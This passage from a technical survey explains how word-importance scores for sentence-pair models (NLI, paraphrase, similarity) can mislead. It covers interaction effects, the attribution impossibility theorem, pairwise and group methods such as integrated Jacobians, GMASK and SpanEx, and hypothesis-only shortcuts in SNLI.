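If we subtract the errors for the two single words from the error for the joint effect, we get I. So whatever the scores are, the absolute values of the three errors must add up to at least |I|, which is 0.6 in both the AND and the OR model.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves lower bounds of this kind for products of many features. The paper studies networks built to output a sum of contributions, but the arithmetic also applies to scores computed afterwards. In its calculations, the smallest achievable total error grew exponentially with the number of features. Some of that growth occurs because the total includes the error on every subset of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. The paper also proves that the error can fall to zero if contributions are assigned to groups of features rather than single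 features, with at most one group for each product in the formula.

### Where the credit for a match goes

The invented numbers in the earlier LIME example are a milder version of the AND model. Their interaction term is 0.92 − 0.62 − 0.55 + 0.50 = 0.25. Without "banjo" in the other text, "guitar" adds only 0.05. The Shapley value of "guitar" is 0.175, which is that 0.05 plus half of the interaction term (0.125), so most of the colour on "guitar" comes from its relation to "banjo".

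The same division applies to combinations of any size. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, recommend reading the Shapley value in this form:

φᵢ = Σ I_S / |S|

The sum runs over every set S that contains word i. I_S is the effect that arises only when all the words in S are present, and it is divided equally among them. Chen and colleagues point out that the critical interactions in a sentence pair tend to form between words from different sentences, so the shares usually go to words in both. The interface then colours one word in the premise and one in the hypothesis without showing that they are connected.

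Leave-one-out gives every word in the set the full I_S instead of a share, so comparing the two lists of scores can reveal an interaction. With only two words, the gap between each word's two scores is exactly I/2. With 15 words, a gap shows that a word takes part in some combination, but not which other words are in it. A word with no gap may also belong to two combinations that cancel out.

Equal shares can explain the colour on "man". If a model raised the probability from 0.3 to 0.9 only when "man" was in both texts and "guitar" and "banjo" were also present, each of the four words would get 0.6 / 4 = 0.15. "Man" would then correctly be as bright as "banjo".

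Matched words can also confuse the scoring methods. Suppose the probability is 0.9 when both texts contain "man", 0.5 when only one does, and 0.8 when neither does (again invented). A model might behave this way if it assumed the same person unless one text mentioned a man and the other didn't. Leave-one-out gives each "man" a score of 0.4, which could easily be the highest in the pair. The Shapley value is

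½(0.5 − 0.8) + ½(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.05,

which is close to nothing. Deleting one "man" breaks the match, while deleting both removes the question of a match altogether. Neither score tells the user that the model was comparing the two copies.

A high score for "a" is harder to defend, but the decomposable attention model could produce one. Deleting "a" from the hypothesis shifts its attention weight to other words, which slightly changes the counterpart of every premise word. Suppose "a" has an interaction of 0.05 with each of the eight premise words, "guitar" and "banjo" have an interaction of 0.30 with each other, and each interaction is split equally between its two words. "A" then gets 0.20 in total, "guitar" 0.175 and "banjo" 0.15. The article ranks first, although its interaction with any single word is only a sixth of the one between the instruments. It is unknown whether this happened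 in the model that Chen and colleagues explained.

For similarity models, the split between the texts can be completely uninformative. Take a simplified Siamese encoder that adds up fixed word vectors uᵢ in one text and vⱼ in the other, and returns the product of the two sums:

(Σᵢ uᵢ)ᵀ(Σⱼ vⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀvⱼ

Every term contains one word from each text, so no word affects the score by itself. If absent words become zero vectors, Shapley values split each term equally between its two words, as do integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline. Each text then receives exactly half the total credit for every pair. A word's score is half the sum of its products with all the words in the other text, so a strong match with one word and a strong mismatch with another can cancel out and leave it uncoloured. Real encoders mix the words within each text and usually divide by the lengths of the vectors,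 so the split need not be exactly even.

### The impossibility theorem

In these examples, the scores fail because words interact. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that scoring methods with two particular properties can mislead even when features do not interact.

A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its average output on the baseline:

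Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here X is drawn from the baseline, which may be a single input or a whole dataset. A method is linear if, for any additive model f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature j gets the same score as it would if fⱼ were the entire model. Integrated gradients (under mild smoothness conditions) and the usual version of SHAP have both properties.

The theorem is about a user who wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved a little, and who sees only the scores. For example, the user may want to know whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output, or whether changing it has any effect. The theorem has two conditions:

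- The feature can vary within a range around its current value, and the baseline has some chance of falling outside that range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that follow any behaviour in question inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Say the user must choose between "rises" and "falls". Specificity is the probability that the user's rule correctly answers "rises", taken at its lowest over all models with that behaviour. Sensitivity is the corresponding probability for "falls". Then, for any rule based on the scores,

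specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so the scores cannot guarantee better results than guessing unless the user knows something more about the model.

The proof uses two models that behave in opposite ways near the input but give the feature the same score. Suppose the feature has the value 1 and the baseline is 0. Both models output 0.9 at 1 and 0.3 at 0. As the feature increases from 0.9 to 1.1, one model's output rises and the other's falls. In each model, a straight line connects this range to the baseline. A complete method must give the feature a score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 in both models. By changing the slope of the line outside the range, Bilodeau and colleagues can combine any local behaviour with any score. Linearity lets them do the same for one feature of a larger model, as long as the model is a sum of single-feature functions.

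Those counterexamples have no interactions, so the theorem describes a different problem from the one in the AND and OR models. A method could solve one problem and still have the other.

In text, the local change would be replacing one word with another. Two models might both give contradiction a probability of 0.9 with "guitar" in the premise and 0.3 with a mask token in its place. With "violin" instead, one might still output 0.9 and the other 0.2. "Guitar" scores 0.6 in both models, so the score can't be used to tell how either one treats other instruments. Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem for continuous features, but they note that the proof also works for discrete features with more than a few values, such as words drawn from a vocabulary. The construction doesn't work if each word can only be kept or deleted. If the user only wants to know the effect of deleting a word, and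 the words don't interact, the score is exactly right.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem does not cover leave-one-out, because leave-one-out is not complete: its scores in the AND model add up to 1.2, although the probability rose by only 0.6. Nor does it cover plain gradients, LIME, attention weights or learned masks. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is a perfect test of whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. They also leave out the version of SHAP that fills in absent features according to the features still present, although they expect a similar result to hold there.

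It also does not prove that the scores are wrong for any particular trained model. The guarantee fails in the worst case, but training might avoid the models for which it fails. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the scores to guess whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images. They tested no text models, so these results suggest only that sentence-pair models could have the same problem.

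A correct score can also mislead people who take it to measure something else. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials in which Liu, Rizzo and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival result. A value near zero means only that the feature's average contribution, compared with the baseline, was small. In the example with two copies of "man", 0.05 is a correct Shapley value, but deleting either copy lowers the probability by 0.4.

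The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to state the question exactly and then query the model until the answer is clear. Suppose the question is whether changing one feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, and the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature. Testing n random values never raises a false alarm when the feature has no effect, and it detects a real effect with a probability of

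1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries detect it about 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises exponentially when the question covers many features at once. In an example with ten features, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

For a sentence pair, a user might want to know whether the model needs both instruments or only one. This takes four runs: the whole pair, the pair without "guitar", the pair without "banjo" and the pair without either. The interaction term then gives the answer directly, and methods that score word pairs start from similar calculations. But the user still has to decide what "without" means, because masking "banjo" instead of deleting it may change the interaction term. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, puts the meaning of absence first among the mathematical choices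 it uses to organise the field.

### Replies and later results

Enouen and Liu object to part of the argument. They argue that SHAP measures how far a feature raises the output above its average, and that testing whether it predicts the slope is ill-posed. They are right about what SHAP computes, but the clinical-trial example shows that people do use the scores to predict the effect of changes. The theorem is therefore still a useful warning, even if SHAP was never meant to predict those effects.

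Enouen and Liu also prove that SHAP scores are enough to answer every question about a model if and only if the possible models have no interactions. This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' counterexamples, which also have no interactions, because the two results assume that the user sees different amounts of information. Enouen and Liu assume that the user has the scores for every value each feature could take, and that SHAP fills in absent features according to the ones still present. In an additive model, those scores are enough to reconstruct the whole function, but the single list of scores that a highlight displays is not. Once features interact, even the full set of scores is not enough to distinguish all the possible models.

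As a practical check, Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model, with one function per feature, on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy, SHAP scores are generally trustworthy on that data, and if it can't, users should be wary. They describe the accuracy gap as extremely large in vision and language, though they demonstrate it on photographs of birds. An additive model of a sentence pair could learn that "banjo" often appears in contradictions, but it could not compare "banjo" with "guitar", so it should be much less accurate than the original on any task that requires comparing the two texts.

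*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an explanation narrows down the possible models. It starts with all the functions that fit the prediction and what the user already knows. An explanation is informative if the functions that also fit the explanation form a less complex set, meaning one less able to fit random labels. SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if it must be a shallow one. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, where gradients succeed, because a gradient describes the function at one point and doesn't limit its behavior a short distance away.

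Günther and colleagues prove these results for tabular data. They suggest either disclosing limits on how complex or changeable the model is, or certifying that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. For a sentence pair, certifying an explanation might mean checking that the highlight stays the same when someone replaces "guitar" with "violin".

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* proposes correcting the Shapley calculation itself with new value functions, the rules that assign a value to a set of features when the others are absent. A better rule can remove some misleading scores. But two interchangeable words still receive equal shares of the total under any such rule, so the scores can't show whether the model needs both words or just one.

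Scores for pairs of words would separate the AND model from the OR model, but they have the same problem with interactions among three or more words. Enouen and Liu prove that an extension of SHAP to groups of up to k features can be used to answer every question only if no interaction involves more than k features. If the conflict between the instruments depends on "man" matching "man", the interaction involves four words, and a method that scores pairs has to divide its effect among them.

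## Scores for word pairs, groups and phrases

When "guitar" and "banjo" affect the output only together, an explanation needs a joint score for both words. Several methods score pairs of words, groups of words or pairs of phrases. Siamese encoders are the easiest case because they combine the two texts in a single product at the end.

### A matrix for Siamese encoders

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended integrated gradients to two inputs. Their model returns f(a, b) = e(a)ᵀe(b), where e is the encoder and a and b are the input vectors of the two texts. Ordinary integrated gradients compares the output on the real input with the output on a baseline. With two texts and two baselines, r_a and r_b, there are four outputs to compare:

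f(a, b) − f(a, r_b) − f(r_a, b) + f(r_a, r_b)

This is the interaction term of the AND and OR models, with whole texts in place of single words. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. Write the four-part difference as a double integral of the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ, summed over every coordinate i of the first text and j of the second. This derivative measures how much the effect of changing xᵢ depends on yⱼ.
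2. Use the product form of f. Because the encoding of each text depends on that text alone, the mixed derivative splits into one factor per text, and so does the integral.
3. Integrate each factor along the straight line from the baseline to the real text.

The result is a score for every pair of coordinates:

Aᵢⱼ = (a − r_a)ᵢ (J_aᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ (b − r_b)ⱼ

(J_a)ₖᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂eₖ(r_a + α(a − r_a))/∂xᵢ dα

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, each entry is the rate at which coordinate k of the encoding changes with coordinate i of the input. J_a averages this table along the line, so Möller and colleagues call it an integrated Jacobian. Summing over the coordinates that belong to each pair of tokens gives a matrix with one row per token of one text and one column per token of the other.

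For the simplified encoder, which only adds up fixed word vectors, the rates are constant, and with an all-zero baseline the entry for two words is uᵢᵀvⱼ. The matrix therefore keeps these terms separate, while single-word scores have to merge them. The table gives an example with invented entries for "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing", with a similarity of 0.76.

| | three | men | are | singing | Row total |
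|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **two** | −0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| **men** | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| **are** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| **singing** | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The row total for "two" is negative, but only the entry of −0.12 shows that the clash with "three" is the reason.

### What an exact matrix costs

The entries add up to the similarity score only if the three terms containing a baseline are zero. Möller and colleagues use a sequence of padding tokens as long as the text for the baseline. They subtract its encoding from every encoding the model produces, so the baseline becomes the zero vector. Cosine similarity is then undefined for the baseline, because it divides by the length of each vector and the zero vector's length is zero. They use the dot product instead.

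Both changes alter the model's scores, so the encoder needs fine-tuning afterwards. On a standard similarity test, the best adjusted model reached a rank correlation with human ratings of 85.9, compared with 87.6 without the adjustment. Möller and colleagues consider this drop modest. But both figures use cosine similarity, while the matrix explains the dot product, for which the adjusted model reached only 82.6. Using scores that have an exact explanation therefore lowers the correlation by five points rather than 1.7.

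Another problem is that the fine-tuned model is not the one a developer has already deployed. In 2024, Möller and colleagues published an approximate version that works on unmodified models. Opitz and colleagues report that its results correlate sufficiently with the exact ones. However, the entries are no longer guaranteed to add up to the score, because the baseline terms of an unmodified model may not be zero.

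Even the exact version approximates the integral with a sum over N points on the line, and the number of points needed depends on which layer the matrix starts from. For the best model, Möller and colleagues needed only 50 points to reduce the error to about 0.005 when they started from the vectors of layer 9. From layer 7, they needed 1,000 points to reach 0.002. For layers closer to the input, the error had not started to converge at 2,500 points, the most they could run. The accurate matrices for this model therefore describe vectors that already mix in content from neighbouring tokens, so the size of an entry labelled "coffee" may depend partly on the words around "coffee". A different model of the same depth had an error of only about 0.01 at the input words.

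The choice of layer can also change what a user concludes. In one example, the word "poorly" reverses the meaning of a sentence. The matrices from layers 7 and 11 give the word a negative contribution, but the matrix from the final output vectors does not show this effect. Across 1,000 test pairs, 38% of the entries from layer 11 were negative, while 95% of those from the output were positive.

According to Opitz and colleagues, building the matrix takes two backward passes for each coordinate of the text vector, or 1,536 passes for a vector of 768 coordinates. Memory use grows with the length of the text. If each token also has 768 coordinates, the Jacobian holds about 9 million numbers for a 15-token sentence and about 300 million for a 512-token passage. BiLRP, a related method, has the same structure but fills the two matrices by passing relevance backwards through the network layer by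 layer.

Some search models avoid the calculation because they compare tokens directly. ColBERT keeps one vector for every token, finds the best match in the document for each query token, and adds up the matches:

sim(x, y) = Σₜ maxᵤ qₜᵀcᵤ

where qₜ and cᵤ are the vectors of query token t and document token u. The matrix of products is part of the model, so showing it requires no gradients. Opitz and colleagues warn that these are last-layer vectors, which makes a match between two positions weaker evidence of a match between the two words that stand there.

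### Groups of words that span both texts

Cross-encoders encode both texts together, so their output can't be decomposed as a product of two separate encodings. Chen and colleagues designed GMASK to work on any model, including cross-encoders, without scoring every pair of words. It sorts the words of both texts into groups and learns which group the prediction depends on.

As with other learned masks, each word i has a switch Wᵢ that keeps it (1) or blanks it out (0). GMASK builds the switch from two random choices. Zᵢ is the group to which word i belongs, and G is the group that survives:

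Wᵢ = 1 if Zᵢ = G, and 0 otherwise.

All the words of a group therefore stay or disappear together. The method learns φᵢ(g), the probability that word i belongs to group g, and ψ(g), the probability that group g survives. It does so by minimising

L(y, ỹ) − γ₁[H(Z¹) + H(Z²)] + γ₂H(G)

The first term penalises masks that change the prediction. Here y is the model's output on the whole pair, and ỹ is its output on the words the mask keeps. H is entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread. H(Z¹) and H(Z²) describe how the words of the first and second text are distributed over the groups, so the second term favours assignments that put some words from each text in every group. The last term concentrates importance in one or a few groups. Chen and colleagues set γ₁ to 10 and γ₂ to 1.

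The final score of a word is the probability that it survives:

θᵢ = Σ_g φᵢ(g)ψ(g)

Suppose there are two groups, with importance 0.9 and 0.1. If "guitar" belongs to the first group with probability 0.8, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If "man" belongs to that group with probability 0.3, it scores 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

To save time, Chen and colleagues first run an ordinary single-word mask and pass only its top ten words to GMASK. The number of groups is the number of remaining words in whichever text has fewer. The amount of computation then grows with the number of words times the number of groups, instead of with the square of the number of words. GMASK is still slow, taking about 43 seconds per pair to explain BERT on their graphics card, compared with 13 to 14 seconds for LIME and less than one second for the single-word mask.

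On the running example, GMASK put "electric", "guitar" and "banjo" in the important groups and "man" and "a" in the unimportant ones. This grouping looks much more sensible than the single-word highlight, but it doesn't show whether the model needed to match "man" with "man".

### Testing GMASK

The tests cover the decomposable attention model and BERT on e-SNLI and three datasets of pairs labelled as paraphrases or not. Of these three, Quora and QQP contain questions, and MRPC contains longer sentences. For each pair, Chen and colleagues removed the top word, then the top two, and so on up to ten, and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted label. This average is a version of comprehensiveness, so higher is better. The rival methods include L2X, which trains a network to select informative words, and IBA, which adds noise to the words' vectors to measure how much information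 the prediction needs from each.

| Model | Dataset | LIME | L2X | IBA | Single-word mask | GMASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | e-SNLI | 0.286 | 0.299 | 0.354 | 0.324 | 0.361 |
| | Quora | 0.120 | 0.128 | 0.137 | 0.140 | 0.142 |
| | QQP | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.104 | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| | MRPC | 0.064 | 0.035 | 0.109 | 0.064 | 0.091 |
| BERT | e-SNLI | 0.221 | 0.310 | 0.282 | 0.292 | 0.319 |
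| | Quora | 0.153 | 0.119 | 0.199 | 0.232 | 0.309 |
| | QQP | 0.110 | 0.134 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.181 |
| | MRPC | 0.062 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.130 | 0.200 |

With BERT, GMASK did best on all four datasets, by a large margin on Quora. With the decomposable attention model, it did best by only a small margin on e-SNLI and Quora, and did worse than IBA on QQP and MRPC.

Chen and colleagues conclude from the BERT results that BERT tends to rely on correlations between words. The results don't fully support this conclusion. GMASK starts from the single-word mask's selection and then searches again, so part of its lead over that mask could come from the second search rather than the groups. Running the second search with words assigned to groups at random would help separate the two explanations.

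Another test measured how often the model gave the same label when it saw only the top words. With GMASK's top four words, BERT kept its label about 80% of the time on every dataset except MRPC, where the sentences are about twice as long. The decomposable attention model kept its label on MRPC almost regardless of which method chose the words. Its accuracy there was only 68.3%, and a model that gave nearly every pair the same label would produce this pattern, so the test provides little evidence about the explanations there.

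The five methods differ on a pair of questions about Viking helmets, which BERT correctly labelled as paraphrases. Only GMASK ranked both "horned" from the first question and "horns" from the second among its top four words. LIME picked out "helmets", which both questions contain, while IBA and the single-word mask each highlighted a question mark. Chen and colleagues call the question mark untrustworthy. It looks wrong, but Javorský and colleagues suspected that punctuation had helped their paraphrase model, so a deletion test on this pair would be better evidence than its appearance.

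GMASK has a weakness that comes from its objective. If each text's words are spread evenly over t groups, the average score θ in each text is 1/t, whatever the model did, and the large value of γ₁ pushes the scores towards this average. GMASK could therefore give premise words a fair amount of colour even if the model ignored the premise. The method is also designed to find groups that contain words from both texts, so finding one isn't evidence that the model compared them.

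θ is again one number per word, so an interface that displays only θ does not show which words were grouped together.

### Pairwise scores for cross-encoders

Other methods score each pair of words in a cross-encoder. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) describes three lines of work, based on interaction Shapley values, integrated gradients and attention.

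Interaction Shapley values average the interaction term of two words over every set S of other words. In the version that Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, the score for words i and j is

Iᵢⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · [f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S)]

With only two words, this score is the interaction term. Larger combinations are harder to recognise from pair scores. Suppose the probability rises by 0.6 only when four words are all present: "guitar", "banjo" and both copies of "man". Each of the six pairs among those words then scores 0.2, so the user sees six equally strong connections that add up to 1.2, twice the real effect.

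Integrated Hessians, from Janizek and colleagues (2021), apply integrated gradients twice. The first pass gives "guitar" a score that depends on the whole input, and the second measures how much of that score comes from "banjo". The scores for "guitar" with every word, including itself, add up to its integrated-gradients score. A word's score with itself can include more than its separate effect. For the function f(x, y) = xy with a baseline of zero, neither input has any effect alone, yet the method gives x with itself a quarter of the output and y with itself another quarter. The integrated Jacobian would assign the whole output to the pair.

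Attention attribution, from Hao and colleagues (2021), scores the connections inside the network. For a matrix A of attention weights, it computes

A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂f(αA)/∂A dα

which multiplies each weight by the average gradient of the output as the weights grow from zero. Unlike raw attention, these scores depend on which label the user wants to explain. A large weight between "man" and "man" gets a score near zero if changing it hardly moves the output. Hao and colleagues link the strongest connections into a tree, and Ye and colleagues later extended the approach to multiple layers.

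The computation for all three approaches grows with the square of the input length. The running example has 15 words and 105 pairs, of which 56 connect the premise with the hypothesis. Even the smallest calculation, which deletes each of those 56 pairs once and ignores all other contexts, takes 72 model runs, compared with 16 for leave-one-out. Two 200-word texts have 40,000 pairs between them.

### SpanEx and relations between phrases

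People would often state a reason by pairing phrases rather than single words. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", they might contrast "two women" with "two men" and "are running" with "are walking". Ray Choudhury and colleagues collected relations of this kind in SpanEx, a dataset of 7,071 sentence pairs, with 3,865 from SNLI and 3,206 from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia.

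Three professional annotators marked every pair. They first connected the largest meaningful phrases and then any smaller ones inside them, usually single words, and gave each connection one of these types:

- **Synonym:** both phrases denote the same thing, like "two young children" and "two kids".
- **Antonym:** the phrases are opposed, like "one tan girl" and "a boy".
- **Hypernym:** one phrase is more general than the other, as "a couple" is more general than "two married people".

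Software automatically added exact matches and phrases with no counterpart in the other text. In the running example, exact matching would connect "man" with "man", which the e-SNLI instructions discouraged annotators from marking.

The types correspond to labels. A contradiction needs at least one antonym. For entailment, everything in the hypothesis must match something in the premise or be more general than it, as "dinner" is more general than "French dinner". A neutral hypothesis contains something more specific than the premise, or something with no counterpart in the premise.

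The annotators often chose different phrases. On SNLI, all three marked exactly the same pair of small phrases in only 11% of cases. For large phrases, they agreed in 65% of cases when a one-word overlap in each text counted as agreement. When all three did choose the same small phrases, they agreed strongly on the type, with a kappa of 86 on SNLI and 92 on FEVER. On this scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of that agreement follows from the rules, because the annotators saw the correct label and could use "antonym" only for contradictions.

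### Do models depend on the marked relations?

Ray Choudhury and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of BERT and two of RoBERTa, a similar network. They removed the marked phrases from each pair and measured the fall in the probability of the predicted label, divided by the number of tokens removed. For comparison, they removed random phrases from both texts. They also removed a marked phrase from one text and a random phrase from the other, to test whether the connection between the marked phrases matters or just one of the phrases.

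Among small phrases, the relations expected to matter for a label had more effect than random phrases for every label on both datasets, and more than the half-random comparison in five of six cases. Antonyms, for example, had the largest effect on contradictions. Across all measures and both phrase sizes, the expected relations ranked first in 64% of cases and in the top half in another 31%. For large phrases in FEVER, the random comparisons mostly scored higher, possibly because those phrases contain many irrelevant words.

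Entailment on SNLI was the exception among small phrases, where removing one marked phrase and one random phrase lowered the probability more than removing both marked phrases. Ray Choudhury and colleagues don't explain this result, but the deletion itself may have caused it. In a pair with the premise "All workers joined for a French dinner" and the hypothesis "All workers joined for a dinner", removing "French dinner" and "dinner" leaves two identical fragments, which a model could reasonably still label an entailment. Removing "French dinner" from the premise and "all workers" from the hypothesis leaves a "dinner" that nothing in the premise supports. The second deletion should therefore lower the entailment probability more in a model that compares the phrases correctly. If this is what happened, the exception isn't evidence against the models' use of the relations, but it does show that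 removing both matching phrases is a poor test for entailment.

The effect was larger for relations that all three annotators had marked. Two versions of BERT depended least on the expected relations in the refuted and neutral FEVER pairs. They also classified the annotated examples badly, with F1 scores of 68.9% and 46.8%, while every other model exceeded 81%. Ray Choudhury and colleagues infer that the models and the annotators have similar biases about what matters. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the phrases people connect tend to affect the model's output.

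### Extracting phrase pairs from a model

The relations in SpanEx come from people, so they can't explain a new prediction. Ray Choudhury and colleagues also propose a way to extract phrase pairs from the model:

1. Take the attention weights of the last layer and choose the head that contributes most to the classification.
2. Keep only the weights between tokens in different texts, which gives a network of connections across the pair.
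3. Run the Louvain algorithm, developed for finding communities in large networks, to find groups of tokens with strong connections among themselves.
4. Join neighbouring tokens in each group into phrases, pair the phrases across the texts, and score each pair by the sum of its attention weights.

With only the top three phrase pairs as input, the models kept their accuracy much better than with random phrases. But when those pairs were removed, the probability fell less than it did for the random comparisons. The extracted phrases were therefore often sufficient but not always comprehensive. One would expect this if other words in the input support the same label, as in the OR model, so the three pairs may not be the only evidence the model had.

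The method doesn't show how words are related, so "guitar" and "banjo" would appear as connected but not as opposed. Its phrases can also begin or end in the wrong place. The doubts about attention weights apply here too, although another pairwise score could replace the weights in step 2.

### Models that decide phrase by phrase

A developer who is free to choose the model can make the phrases part of the decision. Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*, split the hypothesis into phrases, each ending with a noun phrase, and also form longer phrases from neighbouring ones. BERT reads the premise with one phrase at a time, while a mask hides the rest of the hypothesis. Two small output layers then decide whether the phrase contradicts the premise and whether it is neutral. A fixed rule gives the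 label of the pair:

- If any phrase contradicts the premise, the label is contradiction.
- If no phrase contradicts it but at least one is neutral, the label is neutral.
- Otherwise, the label is entailment.

For a premise about a man in a black wetsuit walking out of the water, the model marks only "carrying a surfboard" as neutral, and by construction that phrase is the reason the pair is labeled neutral. Training needs no phrase labels because the pair's label also limits how its phrases can be labeled. For example, an entailment can't contain a contradicting or neutral phrase.

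The model reached 90.33% accuracy on SNLI, compared with 90.77% for ordinary BERT. Earlier logical models had lost between three and ten points. When Stacey and colleagues checked phrases that contained the words people had highlighted in e-SNLI, the model's decision matched the correct label in 84.75% of cases, and in 88.29% after training with the highlights.

In the running example, such a model could label "playing banjo" as contradicting the premise. It would not identify "guitar" as the word it conflicts with, because it scores only phrases of the hypothesis. Each phrase decision is also as opaque as any other neural network decision, and Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that it may still rest on a word that happens to predict a label.

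Some relations between sentences can't be traced to a single phrase. After training on 1,000 examples from SICK, a smaller NLI dataset, the model scored below ordinary BERT on HANS, a test set in which every hypothesis reuses words from its premise. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "the doctor paid the actor", but no short phrase in the hypothesis shows this, because the difference is in who paid whom.

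### Interactions in language models

A prompt that contains two documents can run to 1,000 words, which form 499,500 pairs and far more combinations of three or more. *SPEX* (2025) makes it feasible to search for the combinations that matter by assuming that there are few of them. Any function that depends only on which words are present can be written as a sum with one term for each combination of words. If most of those terms are close to zero, a well-chosen set of perturbed inputs can locate the large ones without a separate test for each combination. The technique comes from signal processing, where similar algorithms recover signals made up of a few frequencies.

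*ProxySPEX* (2025) describes SPEX as the first robust method of this kind to scale to about 1,000 features, and aims to use even fewer model runs. It cites evidence that transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and today's language models, do have few large terms. It also cites studies of how networks learn large interactions by building on smaller ones.

For sentence pairs, the main advantage of such a method is that it can score more than two words together. It could report the two copies of "man", "guitar" and "banjo" as one combination instead of six connections. But the assumption that only a few effects are large can fail. In the invented example where "a" interacts weakly with every premise word, a search for a few large effects may miss all eight interactions, although together they outweigh the one between the instruments. *SPEX* warns against over-interpreting its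 results.

### Are matrices too hard to read?

Highlights are popular because people can take them in at a glance, which is harder with a matrix of word pairs. The running example has 15 words to colour, but its matrix has 56 cells. The matrix for a ten-word query and a 600-word document would have 6,000 cells.

Measurements by Möller and colleagues strengthen the objection. In their similarity model, the largest 5% of entries added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, so a few cells don't reliably account for the score. Because entries can be negative, the sum of the largest ones may be much greater than the score or have the opposite sign. Bringing the standard deviation below 5% took at least 78% of all entries, or about 44 cells in a 56-cell matrix.

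Going back to single words doesn't solve this problem, because positive and negative entries can then cancel out. A better compromise might be to draw lines between the few strongest pairs and print the total for the rest. For the two sentences about singing, the interface could show "men" with "men" (0.38), "singing" with "singing" (0.29) and "two" with "three" (−0.12), followed by 0.21 for everything else. Users could tell from a large remainder that the visible pairs don't account for the score.

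Phrases shorten the list further but can include words that did not affect the decision, as the large phrases in FEVER seem to have done. Opitz and colleagues suspect that token scores for long documents will need further explanation. A summary of a matrix can also be unfaithful to it, so a developer would have to test both the summary and the scores.

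## When the odd highlight is right: models that use shortcuts

Even a perfect scoring method would produce strange highlights for a model that classifies pairs in a strange way. NLI models often classify pairs this way because their training pairs contain shortcuts. Some shortcuts are in the hypothesis alone, while others depend on how the two texts match.

### Cues in the hypothesis

For SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it reached 53.9%, compared with 35.4%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language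 Inference*, used a neural encoder instead and reached 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5% on MNLI. Their encoder did better than always choosing the most common label on six of the ten NLI datasets they tried.

The workers' habits probably explain many of the cues that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI:

| Label | Typical words in the hypothesis | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors | replacing "dog", "guitar" or "beach" with something more general |
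| Neutral | tall, sad, because | adding a detail or a reason that the premise doesn't mention |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | negating the premise, putting an active person to sleep, or swapping the dog in a photo for a cat |

Poliak and colleagues measured the strength of a cue as the share of hypotheses containing word w that have label l:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

All 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 containing "sleeping". Of the 20 hypotheses containing "instrument", 90% were entailments.

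Highlights on such words don't always look odd. If the hypothesis were "a man is playing an instrument", a model could label the guitar pair an entailment just because the hypothesis contains "instrument". The highlight would mark that word, and a reader would probably assume that the model had connected it with "guitar".

Other cues, such as length, don't belong to any particular word. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. If a model relied on length, deleting any one word would remove the same small amount of evidence, so leave-one-out would faintly highlight every word of the hypothesis.

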